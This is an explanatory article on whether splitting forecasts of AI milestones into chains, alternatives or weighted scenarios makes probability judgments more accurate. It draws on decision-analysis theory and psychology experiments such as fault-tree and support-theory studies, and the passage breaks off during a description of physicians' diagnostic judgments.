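# Does breaking forecasts into scenarios make probability judgments about AI milestones more accurate?

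## What it means to break a forecast into scenarios

Scenario decomposition is a method of estimating how likely an event is by splitting the forecast into parts, judging each part, and combining the judgments using the rules of probability. People who forecast AI progress often use it because the events they forecast are large and hard to picture whole, such as an AI system that can run a company or do a scientist's entire job. An AI milestone is an event of this kind with a definition and usually a date.

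A forecaster can estimate the probability of an AI milestone by 2030 directly, by weighing everything at once and naming a number. The research literature calls this a "holistic" estimate. Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate how likely different rates of AI progress are, judge the milestone's chances under each, and compute the total. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes the same choice for the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years. A judge could consider the energy situation, the economy and the international scene and arrive at an intuitive figure. The judge could also estimate the chance of an oil embargo, then the chance of a crisis with and without one, and calculate the overall probability. The two figures generally differ, and the paper examines how to reconcile them. A prior question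 is whether the computed figure is any closer to the truth.

### Three ways to take a forecast apart

Every decomposition relies on conditional probability, the probability of one event, A, given that another, B, has happened, written P(A | B). Lindley (1990) gives the example of estimating the probability that a fifty-year-old British man will die within ten years. Actuarial tables give a starting figure. Learning that the man has lung cancer raises it, while learning instead that both his parents and a grandfather are still alive lowers it. The condition can also be something supposed rather than learned. Forecasters mostly use conditions this way, supposing an embargo or a burst of AI progress and asking what would follow.

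**Chain.** A chain consists of steps that must all happen. Suppose a milestone requires that some company build a large enough data centre (A), that the training run there produce a capable enough model (B), and that the model pass an agreed test before the deadline (C). The chain rule gives the probability of all three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Multiplying the three factors, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, gives 0.24. Each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The formula therefore uses the chance of passing the test if the data centre has been built and the training has worked, which is usually much higher than the chance estimated today without those assumptions.

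**List of alternatives.** Here the event happens if any one of several things happens. When no two of them can occur together, their probabilities add:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

A forecaster might split the milestone by who reaches it first: an American company (0.15), a Chinese one (0.07), or anyone else (0.03). Only one can be first, barring a tie, so the probabilities add up to 0.25. If the forecaster instead asked who will reach it at all by 2030, the cases would overlap, and adding their probabilities would double-count futures in which more than one case happens. For two overlapping cases, the forecaster can correct this by subtracting P(A and B). For many, it is easier to compute the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. If the cases are independent, the result is 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)), or 0.233 with the same three numbers. But independence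 is a strong assumption for companies that hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

The choice between these two forms matters in debates about AI risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who models an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who models the danger as a set of conditions any one of which would be enough. Adding a condition to a model like Carlsmith's can't raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and adding one to a model like Soares's can't lower it. Both models simplify, since a real disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

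**Scenario mixture.** A mixture starts from a set of scenarios that exclude one another and between them cover every case. The forecaster gives each scenario a probability, judges the milestone's chances inside each, and averages the results with the scenario probabilities as weights. For a milestone M and scenarios S₁, S₂ and S₃, the law of total probability states:

P(M) = P(S₁) × P(M | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(M | S₂) + P(S₃) × P(M | S₃)

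Take a forecaster who distinguishes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030:

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of the milestone in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Moderate progress | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Rapid progress | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.255 |

The forecast is 0.255, or about one in four. Because it is a weighted average, it must fall between 0.05 and 0.7 whatever the weights. The rapid scenario has a fifth of the weight but supplies more than half of the total. Each row of the table is a short chain (the scenario comes about, and then the milestone happens in it), and the forecaster adds up the rows as alternatives, so the mixture combines the other two forms. Psychologists call this method conditioned assessment, the term used in the title of *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*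 (1996).

Real surveys use scenarios much like these. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they put 47% on moderate progress by 2030 and 14% on rapid progress, which leaves 39% for anything slower. They also forecast economic figures assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The economists judged which scenario would "most closely match" the world of 2030. This wording keeps the scenarios from overlapping and ensures they cover every outcome, because every possible 2030 has a nearest scenario even if none fits exactly.

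### Accuracy, and how coherence differs from it

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. The forecast of 0.255 scores 0.065 if the milestone fails to arrive and 0.555 if it arrives. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles each of these figures.)

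The score has a property that makes it hard to game. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r. The expected score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

and a little calculus shows that it is smallest when r = p. Shading the answer towards a bold or a cautious number can only hurt, by the forecaster's own lights.

A good Brier score requires two abilities. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Lindley and colleagues gave the example of a meteorologist who announces a two-thirds chance of rain on many days, when it rains on only half of them. The meteorologist is poorly calibrated, but the forecasts may still be useful to anyone who knows to read "two thirds" as "a half". The second ability is distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 0.3 for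 every event is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which three to expect, and scores 0.21. A forecaster who said 0.6 for five events, including the three that happen, and 0 for the rest is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.12.

A set of probabilities is coherent if its members agree with one another under the rules of probability, which one can check without waiting for any outcome. In an example from Lindley, Tversky and Brown, one of them estimated what another would die of, giving 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to any other disease and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. Probabilities for a sequence of events can also be incoherent. In another of their examples, somebody gives a 0.4 chance of rain on the first day, a 0.8 chance of rain on the second day if the first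 is wet, and a 0.2 chance of rain on both days. The first two numbers imply that the third should be 0.32.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. If only one of ten AI milestones arrives by its deadline, a forecaster who gave each a 0.9 probability of happening and a 0.1 probability of not happening was coherent, but gets a Brier score of 0.73, where lower is better. A second forecaster who carelessly gave each a 0.1 probability of happening and a 0.8 probability of not happening was incoherent, because the two don't add up to 1, yet the forecasts that the milestones would happen score 0.09. Lindley held that coherence is the *only* constraint on a person's beliefs. That may be right as a theory of what probability is, but coherence alone doesn't prevent forecasts about AI from being wrong.

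Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and they built a questionnaire based on that evidence. This correlation across forecasts doesn't show that making a given forecaster's probabilities coherent will make them more accurate.

A perfectly consistent judge would get the same number from a direct estimate as from any decomposition. This follows from the law of total probability. Every future in which the milestone happens is either slow, moderate or rapid, so the probabilities of those three cases add up to the probability of the milestone. Lindley and colleagues compared this to surveying. Just as the distance between two points is the same whichever third point the surveyor sights from, the probability of an energy crisis is the same whether the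 judge reasons by way of an oil embargo or new methods for using solar energy.

So if the forecaster with the table above gives a direct estimate of 0.15, then that estimate, the probability computed from the table, or both must misstate what the forecaster has reason to believe, and the algebra cannot show which. Decomposition can change accuracy only by changing the errors forecasters make. People forget considerations that a scenario would have brought to mind, and they give different numbers on different days. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* treats a stated probability as an imperfect measurement and compares how much random error each method leaves in the estimate. Decomposition can also add errors, because it requires five or six judgments instead of one.

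AI systems that forecast can have the same problem. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training such systems, includes written guidance on all three forms, which it calls "chained conditionals", "at-least-one-of-k" and "scenario weighting". The guidance tells the system to always combine the probabilities in code. It also warns that "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess", since code prevents arithmetic errors but does not improve the inputs.

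### Why AI milestones are a hard case

Few large AI milestones have resolved, and it takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecasting method from a poor one. Suppose that 25.5% of a class of milestones happen, and that the decomposed forecast for each is 0.255 while the direct estimate is 0.15. The decomposed forecasts would have the better Brier score by 0.011 per question on average, but chance would typically shift the difference on a single question by about 0.09 in either direction. It would take roughly 275 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Questions about benchmark scores may some day resolve in such numbers, but the large milestones will not, and they are far from independent because one year of unexpectedly fast progress brings many of them forward together.

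Many AI milestones are also a long way off. In the spring of 2026 a standing panel of AI experts answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as people across a very wide range of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the median answers: an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, assuming it will, 2050 as the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. An expert who held both median views would multiply the two steps in this chain, 0.8 × 0.5, to get a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and would wait decades for that forecast to be scored.

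Most AI milestones are also one-off events, so there is no historical frequency to look up for something like the arrival of AGI. Lindley and colleagues called such events, which include elections, wars and the outcomes of operations, "essentially unique", and concluded that assessing their probability is a matter of personal judgment.

A forecast of AGI also depends on what counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Researchers who have worked on the subject for decades disagree too. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas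 of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet.

Disputes like this can leave a forecast without a score. In March 2025, the public forecasting site Metaculus closed its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) with the result "Ambiguous". The question concerned a prize for a program that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. The expert panel of 2026 avoided the problem with a vote. Its definition of AGI covers both outperforming skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost, and the result depends on whether more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. This gives a clear answer, but the forecaster must now predict the panel's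 opinions as well as the progress of AI.

Decomposition adds to these difficulties. A direct estimate requires a definition of only the milestone, but a mixture also requires a definition of each scenario. After 2030 ends, someone will have to decide whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid. Only one of the forecaster's three conditional probabilities can then be scored, because the other two scenarios will not have happened.

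## What probability theory says about errors in the parts

There are few resolved AI milestones to score forecasts against, so the case for or against decomposition rests partly on probability theory. A forecaster who splits a question makes several small errors instead of one large one, and their effect on the final estimate depends heavily on whether the parts form a chain, a list or a mixture.

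The effect of errors in the parts also depends on whether they are bias or noise. Bias is error that recurs in the same direction, as when a forecaster habitually says 0.8 for things that happen nine times in ten. Noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next, as when the same person would say 0.5 on Monday and 0.6 on Thursday. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise, which is the square of its standard deviation (roughly, its typical size). Both kinds of error are measured from a "true" probability, which for a one-off event can only mean the figure a forecaster would reach with the same information and no errors of judgment.

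### Errors in a chain

Chains are easiest to analyse in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Suppose that the forecaster's judgment of each logarithm has a bias b and independent noise with standard deviation s. Over n steps the biases add up to nb. Independent noise partly cancels, so only the variances add, to ns². The mean squared error of the total is

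(nb)² + ns²

A direct estimate of the same event has bias B and noise S, so its mean squared error is B² + S². The chain is the better method when its mean squared error is smaller.

With noise alone and s = 0.2 in natural logarithms, a judgment is typically off by a factor of 1.22, so a step with a true probability of 0.6 usually gets an estimate between 0.49 and 0.73. Over five steps the noise grows to 0.45, a factor of 1.56. The chain is then more accurate than an unbiased direct estimate only if the direct estimate is typically off by more than this factor. This requires each of the five judgments to be less than 45% as noisy as the single one they replace.

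Bias does more damage because its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. If five steps each have a true probability of 0.9, the chance of all five is 0.59. A forecaster who puts each step at 0.8 gets 0.33. Each of the five judgments looks reasonable, but the result is little more than half the true probability. On a log scale, the bias is −0.118 per step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per step, bias contributes more than noise to the squared error from the third step on.

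The formula assumes that every step has the same bias and noise, but only for convenience. If the steps differ, their separate biases and variances can be added up. The formula also assumes that the milestone requires every step and that the errors are independent. Logarithms work better for middling probabilities than for high ones, because a forecaster can't overestimate a step whose true probability is 0.9 by more than a factor of 1.11.

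If the estimate of each step in a chain is right on average and the errors are independent, the product is right on average too. So a chain with independent errors comes out systematically low only if the estimates of some steps are systematically low, not merely noisy.

Independence is the least safe of these assumptions. A forecaster who is too gloomy about AI progress this week will probably be too gloomy about the data centre, the training run and the final test alike. If the errors of any two steps have a correlation of r, the noise term becomes

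ns²(1 + (n − 1)r)

With five steps and r = 0.5, the noise variance triples, and the typical error grows from a factor of 1.56 to a factor of 2.17. The breakdown now beats a direct estimate only if each step is less than about a quarter as noisy as that estimate. At r = 1 the noise term is (ns)², which has the same form as the bias term, so noise that all the steps share acts exactly like a bias within that forecast.

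### The same timidity lowers chains and raises lists

Many forecasters avoid extreme numbers, for example by giving 80% when the true probability is 90%, or 4% when it is 2%. This habit lowers the estimate for a chain of likely steps, as in the example above, and raises it for a list of unlikely alternatives. If an event can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 2%, its probability is 10%, but a forecaster who gives each way 4% gets 20%.

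The same timid forecaster would also get a direct estimate wrong, so the comparison needs a model of the timidity. A simple one uses log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is one half and moves further from zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the forecaster shrinks every log odds to 63% of its true size, the amount that turns 0.9 into 0.8. This forecaster distorts small probabilities more than the one above, turning 2% into 8%. The results for four cases are as follows.

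| Event | True probability | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of five steps at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Chain of five steps at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| List of five alternatives at 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| List of two alternatives at 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Decomposition hurts this forecaster in the first and third rows, where the parts are more extreme than the whole. It helps in the other two, where the whole is extreme and the parts are near the middle of the scale, the range in which the forecaster is most reliable. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to whether decomposition will help. For this forecaster, a chain of five steps that each have a 50% chance is less prone to error than a chain of five nearly certain steps. These results assume that the forecaster's errors are worst at the ends of the scale. An overconfident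 forecaster would get the reverse pattern.

### Why later steps need large updates

How far a later step's conditional probability can differ from its unconditional one is easy to underestimate.

Suppose that a forecaster thinks two pictures of AI progress equally likely. In one, ambitious projects mostly work, and each of two steps has a 0.9 chance. In the other they mostly fail, and each step has a 0.1 chance. Within either picture the steps are independent. Each step, taken alone, then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But the probability that both succeed is

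0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The figure of 0.25 is wrong because it uses the chance of the second step before anything is known about the first. Success at the first step raises the probability of the favourable picture from 0.5 to 0.9. Given that success, the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41.

The gap widens with every step. In a chain of five, the correct factors are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, and their product is 0.30. A forecaster who never updates uses 0.5 for every factor and gets 0.03. One who moves each later factor halfway from 0.5 to its correct value gets 0.11.

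The update is hard because the forecaster has to revise a general view of the world based on a supposition. A world in which the data centre was built on time probably also has more money and fewer technical obstacles than the forecaster expected, and these affect the training run too. Forecasters can easily miss this if they suppose only that the data centre exists.

How much to update depends on how far apart the pictures are. With 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct figure for five steps is 0.044 and naive multiplication gives 0.031, a difference few people would argue over. But AI forecasters' pictures differ widely. Failing to update is one of the errors behind what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy". *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* lists Yudkowsky among several writers who argue that multiplying steps reliably gives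 too low an answer.

When the events on a list can happen together, ignoring their shared causes also leads to error, because it overstates the chance that at least one of them happens. With the same two pictures and five companies in place of five steps, each company has a 0.5 chance of reaching the milestone. A forecaster who treats the companies as independent would put the chance that at least one succeeds at 0.97. The correct figure is 0.70, because the companies mostly fail together in the unfavourable picture.

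### Routes and steps left out

The formulas above account for errors in the numbers but not for errors in the structure of the decomposition. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, borrows a distinction from the risk analysts Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier between parameter errors, which are errors in the numbers, and modelling errors, such as leaving out an important component or ignoring a dependence between components. Cho notes that modelling errors are difficult to identify or analyse.

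For a chain, the effect of a missing route is simple to write down. Let S be the case in which every listed step succeeds, and suppose that S guarantees the milestone. If q is the probability of reaching the milestone some other way when S fails, then

P(M) = P(S) + (1 − P(S)) × q

The chain of data centre, training run and test gave a probability of 0.24. If there is still a 10% chance of reaching the milestone when one of those steps fails, perhaps because better algorithms make the large data centre unnecessary, the correct probability is 0.32. Neglected routes matter most when the chain's probability is small. With P(S) = 0.03 and q = 0.05, the correct answer is 0.08, more than twice the chain's. With P(S) = 0.6 and the same q, it is 0.62, so leaving out the other routes makes little difference.

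Leaving out a route to the milestone can only make a chain's estimate too low, while leaving out a necessary step makes it too high. If the missing step has a probability of 0.8, the estimate is a quarter too high. Forgetting an alternative in a list lowers the sum, so careful forecasters add a category for "anyone else". Forgetting a scenario in a mixture makes the forecast too low if the milestone is likelier in that scenario than in the others, and too high if it is less likely.

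### Why mixtures are more forgiving

The total probability is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If every conditional probability is 0.05 too high, the total is also 0.05 too high, however many scenarios there are. Biases don't accumulate as they do when probabilities are multiplied in a chain, and independent random errors partly cancel.

H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer worked this out in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, published in 1988. They borrowed a model from psychological testing, in which each stated number consists of a "true score" plus random error. Write wᵢ for the true score of the probability of scenario i, and cᵢ for that of the milestone's probability within it. Let σᵢ and τᵢ be the standard deviations of the errors in these two numbers. The errors in the scenario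 probabilities may correlate with one another (φᵢⱼ), and so may the errors in the conditional probabilities (ρᵢⱼ), but the model assumes that errors of one type are unrelated to errors of the other. The variance of the computed forecast is then a sum over all pairs of scenarios i and j:

Σᵢ Σⱼ [ cᵢcⱼφᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼτᵢτⱼ + φᵢⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼτᵢτⱼ ]

The first term comes from errors in the scenario probabilities, and the second from errors in the conditional forecasts. The third is the product of the two kinds of error and is usually tiny.

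In the running example of slow, moderate and rapid progress, where the forecast is 0.255, suppose that each conditional forecast has independent noise of 0.05. If the scenario probabilities are exact, the noise in the total is 0.031. Now suppose that the probabilities of slow and rapid progress also vary independently by 0.05 each, and that the probability of moderate progress adjusts so that the three still add up to 1. This variation alone would contribute 0.026, and the two sources together give 0.041. If the conditional errors are perfectly correlated instead, they don't cancel, and the total noise from both sources is 0.056.

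Whether 0.041 is an improvement depends on the direct estimate. Ravinder and colleagues expressed the comparison as a percentage change in error. By that measure, decomposition cuts the error by 49% if the direct estimate has noise of 0.08, but raises it by 36% if that noise is 0.03. Cho reports that they concluded the reduction can be considerable, particularly when people can judge the components more precisely than the target event. They also found that adding components reduces error only up to a point.

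The result is about consistency. A true score is the average answer a person would give if asked the same question many times, with their memory wiped in between, and it can be badly wrong. If a forecaster always gives rapid progress too little weight, that bias adds no random error, so it does not lower the reliability the formula calculates. Cho notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for accurate measurement.

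In 1985 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong concluded, in an argument Cho also sets out, that splitting a quantity into segments that add up improves accuracy when the segments are relatively independent and about equally important, and the information on each is sound. The condition of equal importance is easy to check for mixtures. With noise of 0.05 in each conditional forecast and exact scenario probabilities, three equally likely scenarios leave noise of 0.029 in the total. If one scenario has a probability of 0.9 and the other two share the rest, the noise is 0.045, so making three forecasts instead of one reduces it only slightly.

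### How many scenarios, and which ones

The gains from adding scenarios run out partly because the errors are correlated. Suppose that all scenarios are equally likely, that their conditional forecasts each have noise of 0.05, and that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The noise in the total is 0.041 with three scenarios and 0.037 with ten, but it can't fall below 0.035, the part that the errors share, however many scenarios are added. Each added scenario also needs its own probability, which has its own error.

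Like the early analyses, this calculation assumes that the quality of each judgment stays the same as the number of scenarios grows. In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), Sigrún Andradóttir and Vicki Bier argued that this assumption is unreasonable and, for some of the quantities, mathematically impossible. With fifty scenarios, for example, the average scenario has a probability of 2%, so an estimate of that probability can't be five points too low. The finer scenarios may also be harder to think about, or no more informative than the coarse ones. Andradóttir and Bier therefore let three things vary with the number of scenarios: how much the scenarios reveal about the outcome, how precisely people judge the conditional forecasts, and how precisely they judge the scenario probabilities.

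Depending on the assumptions about these three quantities, decomposition was never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or helpful only near an optimal number of scenarios. The paper concentrates on small numbers of scenarios, which are usual in practice. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) had similarly concluded that estimates built from several factors have an optimum level of detail, and that missing it can cause significant inaccuracies. To get a usable number from either result, a forecaster needs some knowledge of how their own precision changes as the questions get finer.

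The choice of scenarios matters as well as their number. Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modelled how this choice affects the average outcome within each scenario and the spread around that average. When the scenario probabilities are reasonably precise, their results resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups that differ from one another but whose members are similar. For an AI milestone, that favours scenarios defined by the speed of progress over those defined by, say, who wins the next election, unless the election would greatly change the milestone's chances.

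For AI, the hard part is estimating the scenario probabilities precisely. In the running example, shifting 0.1 of probability from moderate to rapid progress raises the forecast by 0.05, because the milestone's chances in the two scenarios differ by 0.5. The larger that difference, the more such a shift matters. In the extreme case, the milestone is certain in one scenario and impossible in the other. The conditional forecasts then contain no error, but estimating the probability of the first scenario is the same task as estimating the milestone's probability directly.

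### Is the reduction in error real?

Cho found some direct support for the theory by having people rate six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and then rate them again two weeks later. Scores changed less between sessions when the ratings were more detailed, with diminishing returns, but the correlation between the two sets of scores did not improve significantly. Because the ratings were preferences with no right answer, the experiment tested noise but not accuracy.

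*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, reports a much larger gain, but that result deserves less weight. The paper considers a defender who must forecast whether an opponent will attack, either by guessing directly or by building the forecast from judgments about the attacker's preferences and expectations of success. In the simulation, the direct guesses had a variance of about 0.056 and the decomposed forecasts had a variance of about 0.000022, some 2,500 times smaller. To have a lower variance than the decomposed forecasts, direct guesses would have to be confined to the range between 0.49 and 0.51.

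But the simulation held the defender's judgments about the attacker fixed and recomputed the answer from 10,000 random draws each time. With no defence, those judgments imply a probability of two thirds, for which chance alone gives a variance of ⅔ × ⅓ ÷ 10,000, or 0.000022. The tiny figure therefore measures the precision of the computer's sampling, and more draws would make it smaller. It includes no error in the parts, while the direct guesses it was compared with were spread at random over all the values the problem allowed.

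All the favourable results require that people can judge the parts better than the whole, which probability theory does not guarantee. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting a judgment can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire the judge. For example, "Will the system pass the test, supposing that a company has built the data centre and that the training run has worked?" may well be an even more unfamiliar question than "Will this system exist by 2030?"

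## Experiments on listing the possibilities one by one

Naming the parts of an event can change a forecaster's probability for it, even before the forecaster does any arithmetic. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by giving different groups different descriptions of the same event. Because the descriptions cover the same outcomes, the groups should give the same answers on average, but they usually don't. Listing cases often makes the event seem more likely, though some lists make it seem less likely.

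### Shortened fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that lists alternatives. For example, to estimate the chance that radioactive waste will escape from a salt mine, engineers list the ways it could happen, such as volcanic activity, accidental drilling or a badly sealed shaft, and judge the importance of each branch.

In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree of possible causes lacks important branches (*Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). One group of college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. A second group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief (vandalism and the like). Both groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and the researchers warned them that the named categories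 probably did not cover everything. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, it would have added their share to "all other problems". The researchers later gave the same two trees to professional mechanics.

| Cause of failure | Students, full tree | Students, shortened tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
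| Fuel system | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Other engine problems | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Starting system | 0.20 | – | 0.11 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.14 | – | 0.25 | – |
| Mischief | 0.05 | – | 0.03 | – |
| All other problems | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" a probability of 0.08. Judging by their answers, it should have risen to 0.47 on the shortened tree, but the students who saw that tree gave it 0.14. They moved about a sixth of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine. A third group, whose tree lacked those three branches instead, gave "all other problems" 0.23 when, by the same measure, it should have had 0.61.

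In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This result matters more for forecasting, because an incomplete list can lower the estimate of the event itself as well as distorting how probability is divided among its causes.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that conclusion implies, moving about 40% of the missing probability to "all other problems", but with only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, the difference from the students is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased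 than people who knew less, but still did not adjust completely.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. People may fail to think of causes that the tree omits, be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or trust the tree as drawn. They found that failing to think of causes broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories sometimes add to the error. An AI forecaster who lists three companies that might reach a milestone first, plus a line for "anyone else", faces the same problem as the students with the shortened tree. The forecaster will probably underestimate the chance of "anyone else", even though that line makes the list logically complete.

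### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has a support value s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

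P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here A is the focal hypothesis, the one the question asks about, and B is the alternative.

Unpacking a hypothesis means replacing a general description with a list of its specific cases. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ can't both be true and together make up A. In the version of the theory that Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out, support then obeys

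s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

"Homicide" therefore has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which in turn has no more than the two cases have in total when people assess them separately. Koehler and colleagues give two reasons. A list can remind people of cases they had overlooked, and it can make the cases they had already thought of more prominent. Unpacking the focal hypothesis into specific cases should therefore raise its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative should lower it.

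The formula also predicts when a person's probabilities will add up to 1. With only two cases they do, whatever the support values are, because each case is the alternative to the other. With more cases, the person judges each one against a vague "something else", which gets less support because its contents aren't listed. The probabilities then add up to more than 1. This is an instance of subadditivity, in which people give a whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts when judging them separately.

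Suppose four cases each have a support of 1, and the judge gives "not A" only half the combined support of the other three cases. The judged probability of A is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The same discounting gives each of the other cases 0.4, so the four probabilities add up to 1.6.

Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 students and staff at Stanford. Participants read that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology and had taken a certain course. They judged the probability of each major on separate questions. The four probabilities should add up to 1, but only seven participants had totals of 1 or less.

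The size of the error depended on the evidence. Totals were higher when the course was one that social scientists typically take, such as statistics, than when it was French literature or modern physics. Koehler and colleagues explained this with a second formula, in which w is the fraction of its members' support that "not A" retains and b is a positive constant:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

If b is 0.1 and four cases each have a support of 1, w is 0.9 and the judged probabilities total 1.08. If stronger evidence raises all four supports to 5, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 1.6. By the rules of probability, evidence that favours every case equally should leave their probabilities unchanged. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes the same pattern in a murder story with five suspects, where the total rose when participants read more incriminating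 information about all five.

The competition between AI companies has this structure. News of fast progress makes it easier to picture each of five companies reaching a milestone first, so a forecaster who answers a separate question about each company may raise all five probabilities, although only one company can be first. Brenner and Koehler suggest that people neglect rivals most when asked about the favourite. People asked whether a popular incumbent will win an election may weigh the reasons the incumbent could lose without considering each challenger, while people asked about an outsider are more likely to think through the stronger candidates one by one.

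Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. This is a reason to ask forecasters how many times an event would happen in 100 similar cases, but most AI milestones are one-off events with no similar cases.

### Physicians and search planners

Professional experience protects people only partly. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 physicians in training at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half judged a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone knew that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

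Physicians given the short list assigned "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. Those given the long list assigned 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. The short-list group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the long-list group gave it 16%. The probabilities added up correctly in both groups, so a coherence check would not have revealed the difference.

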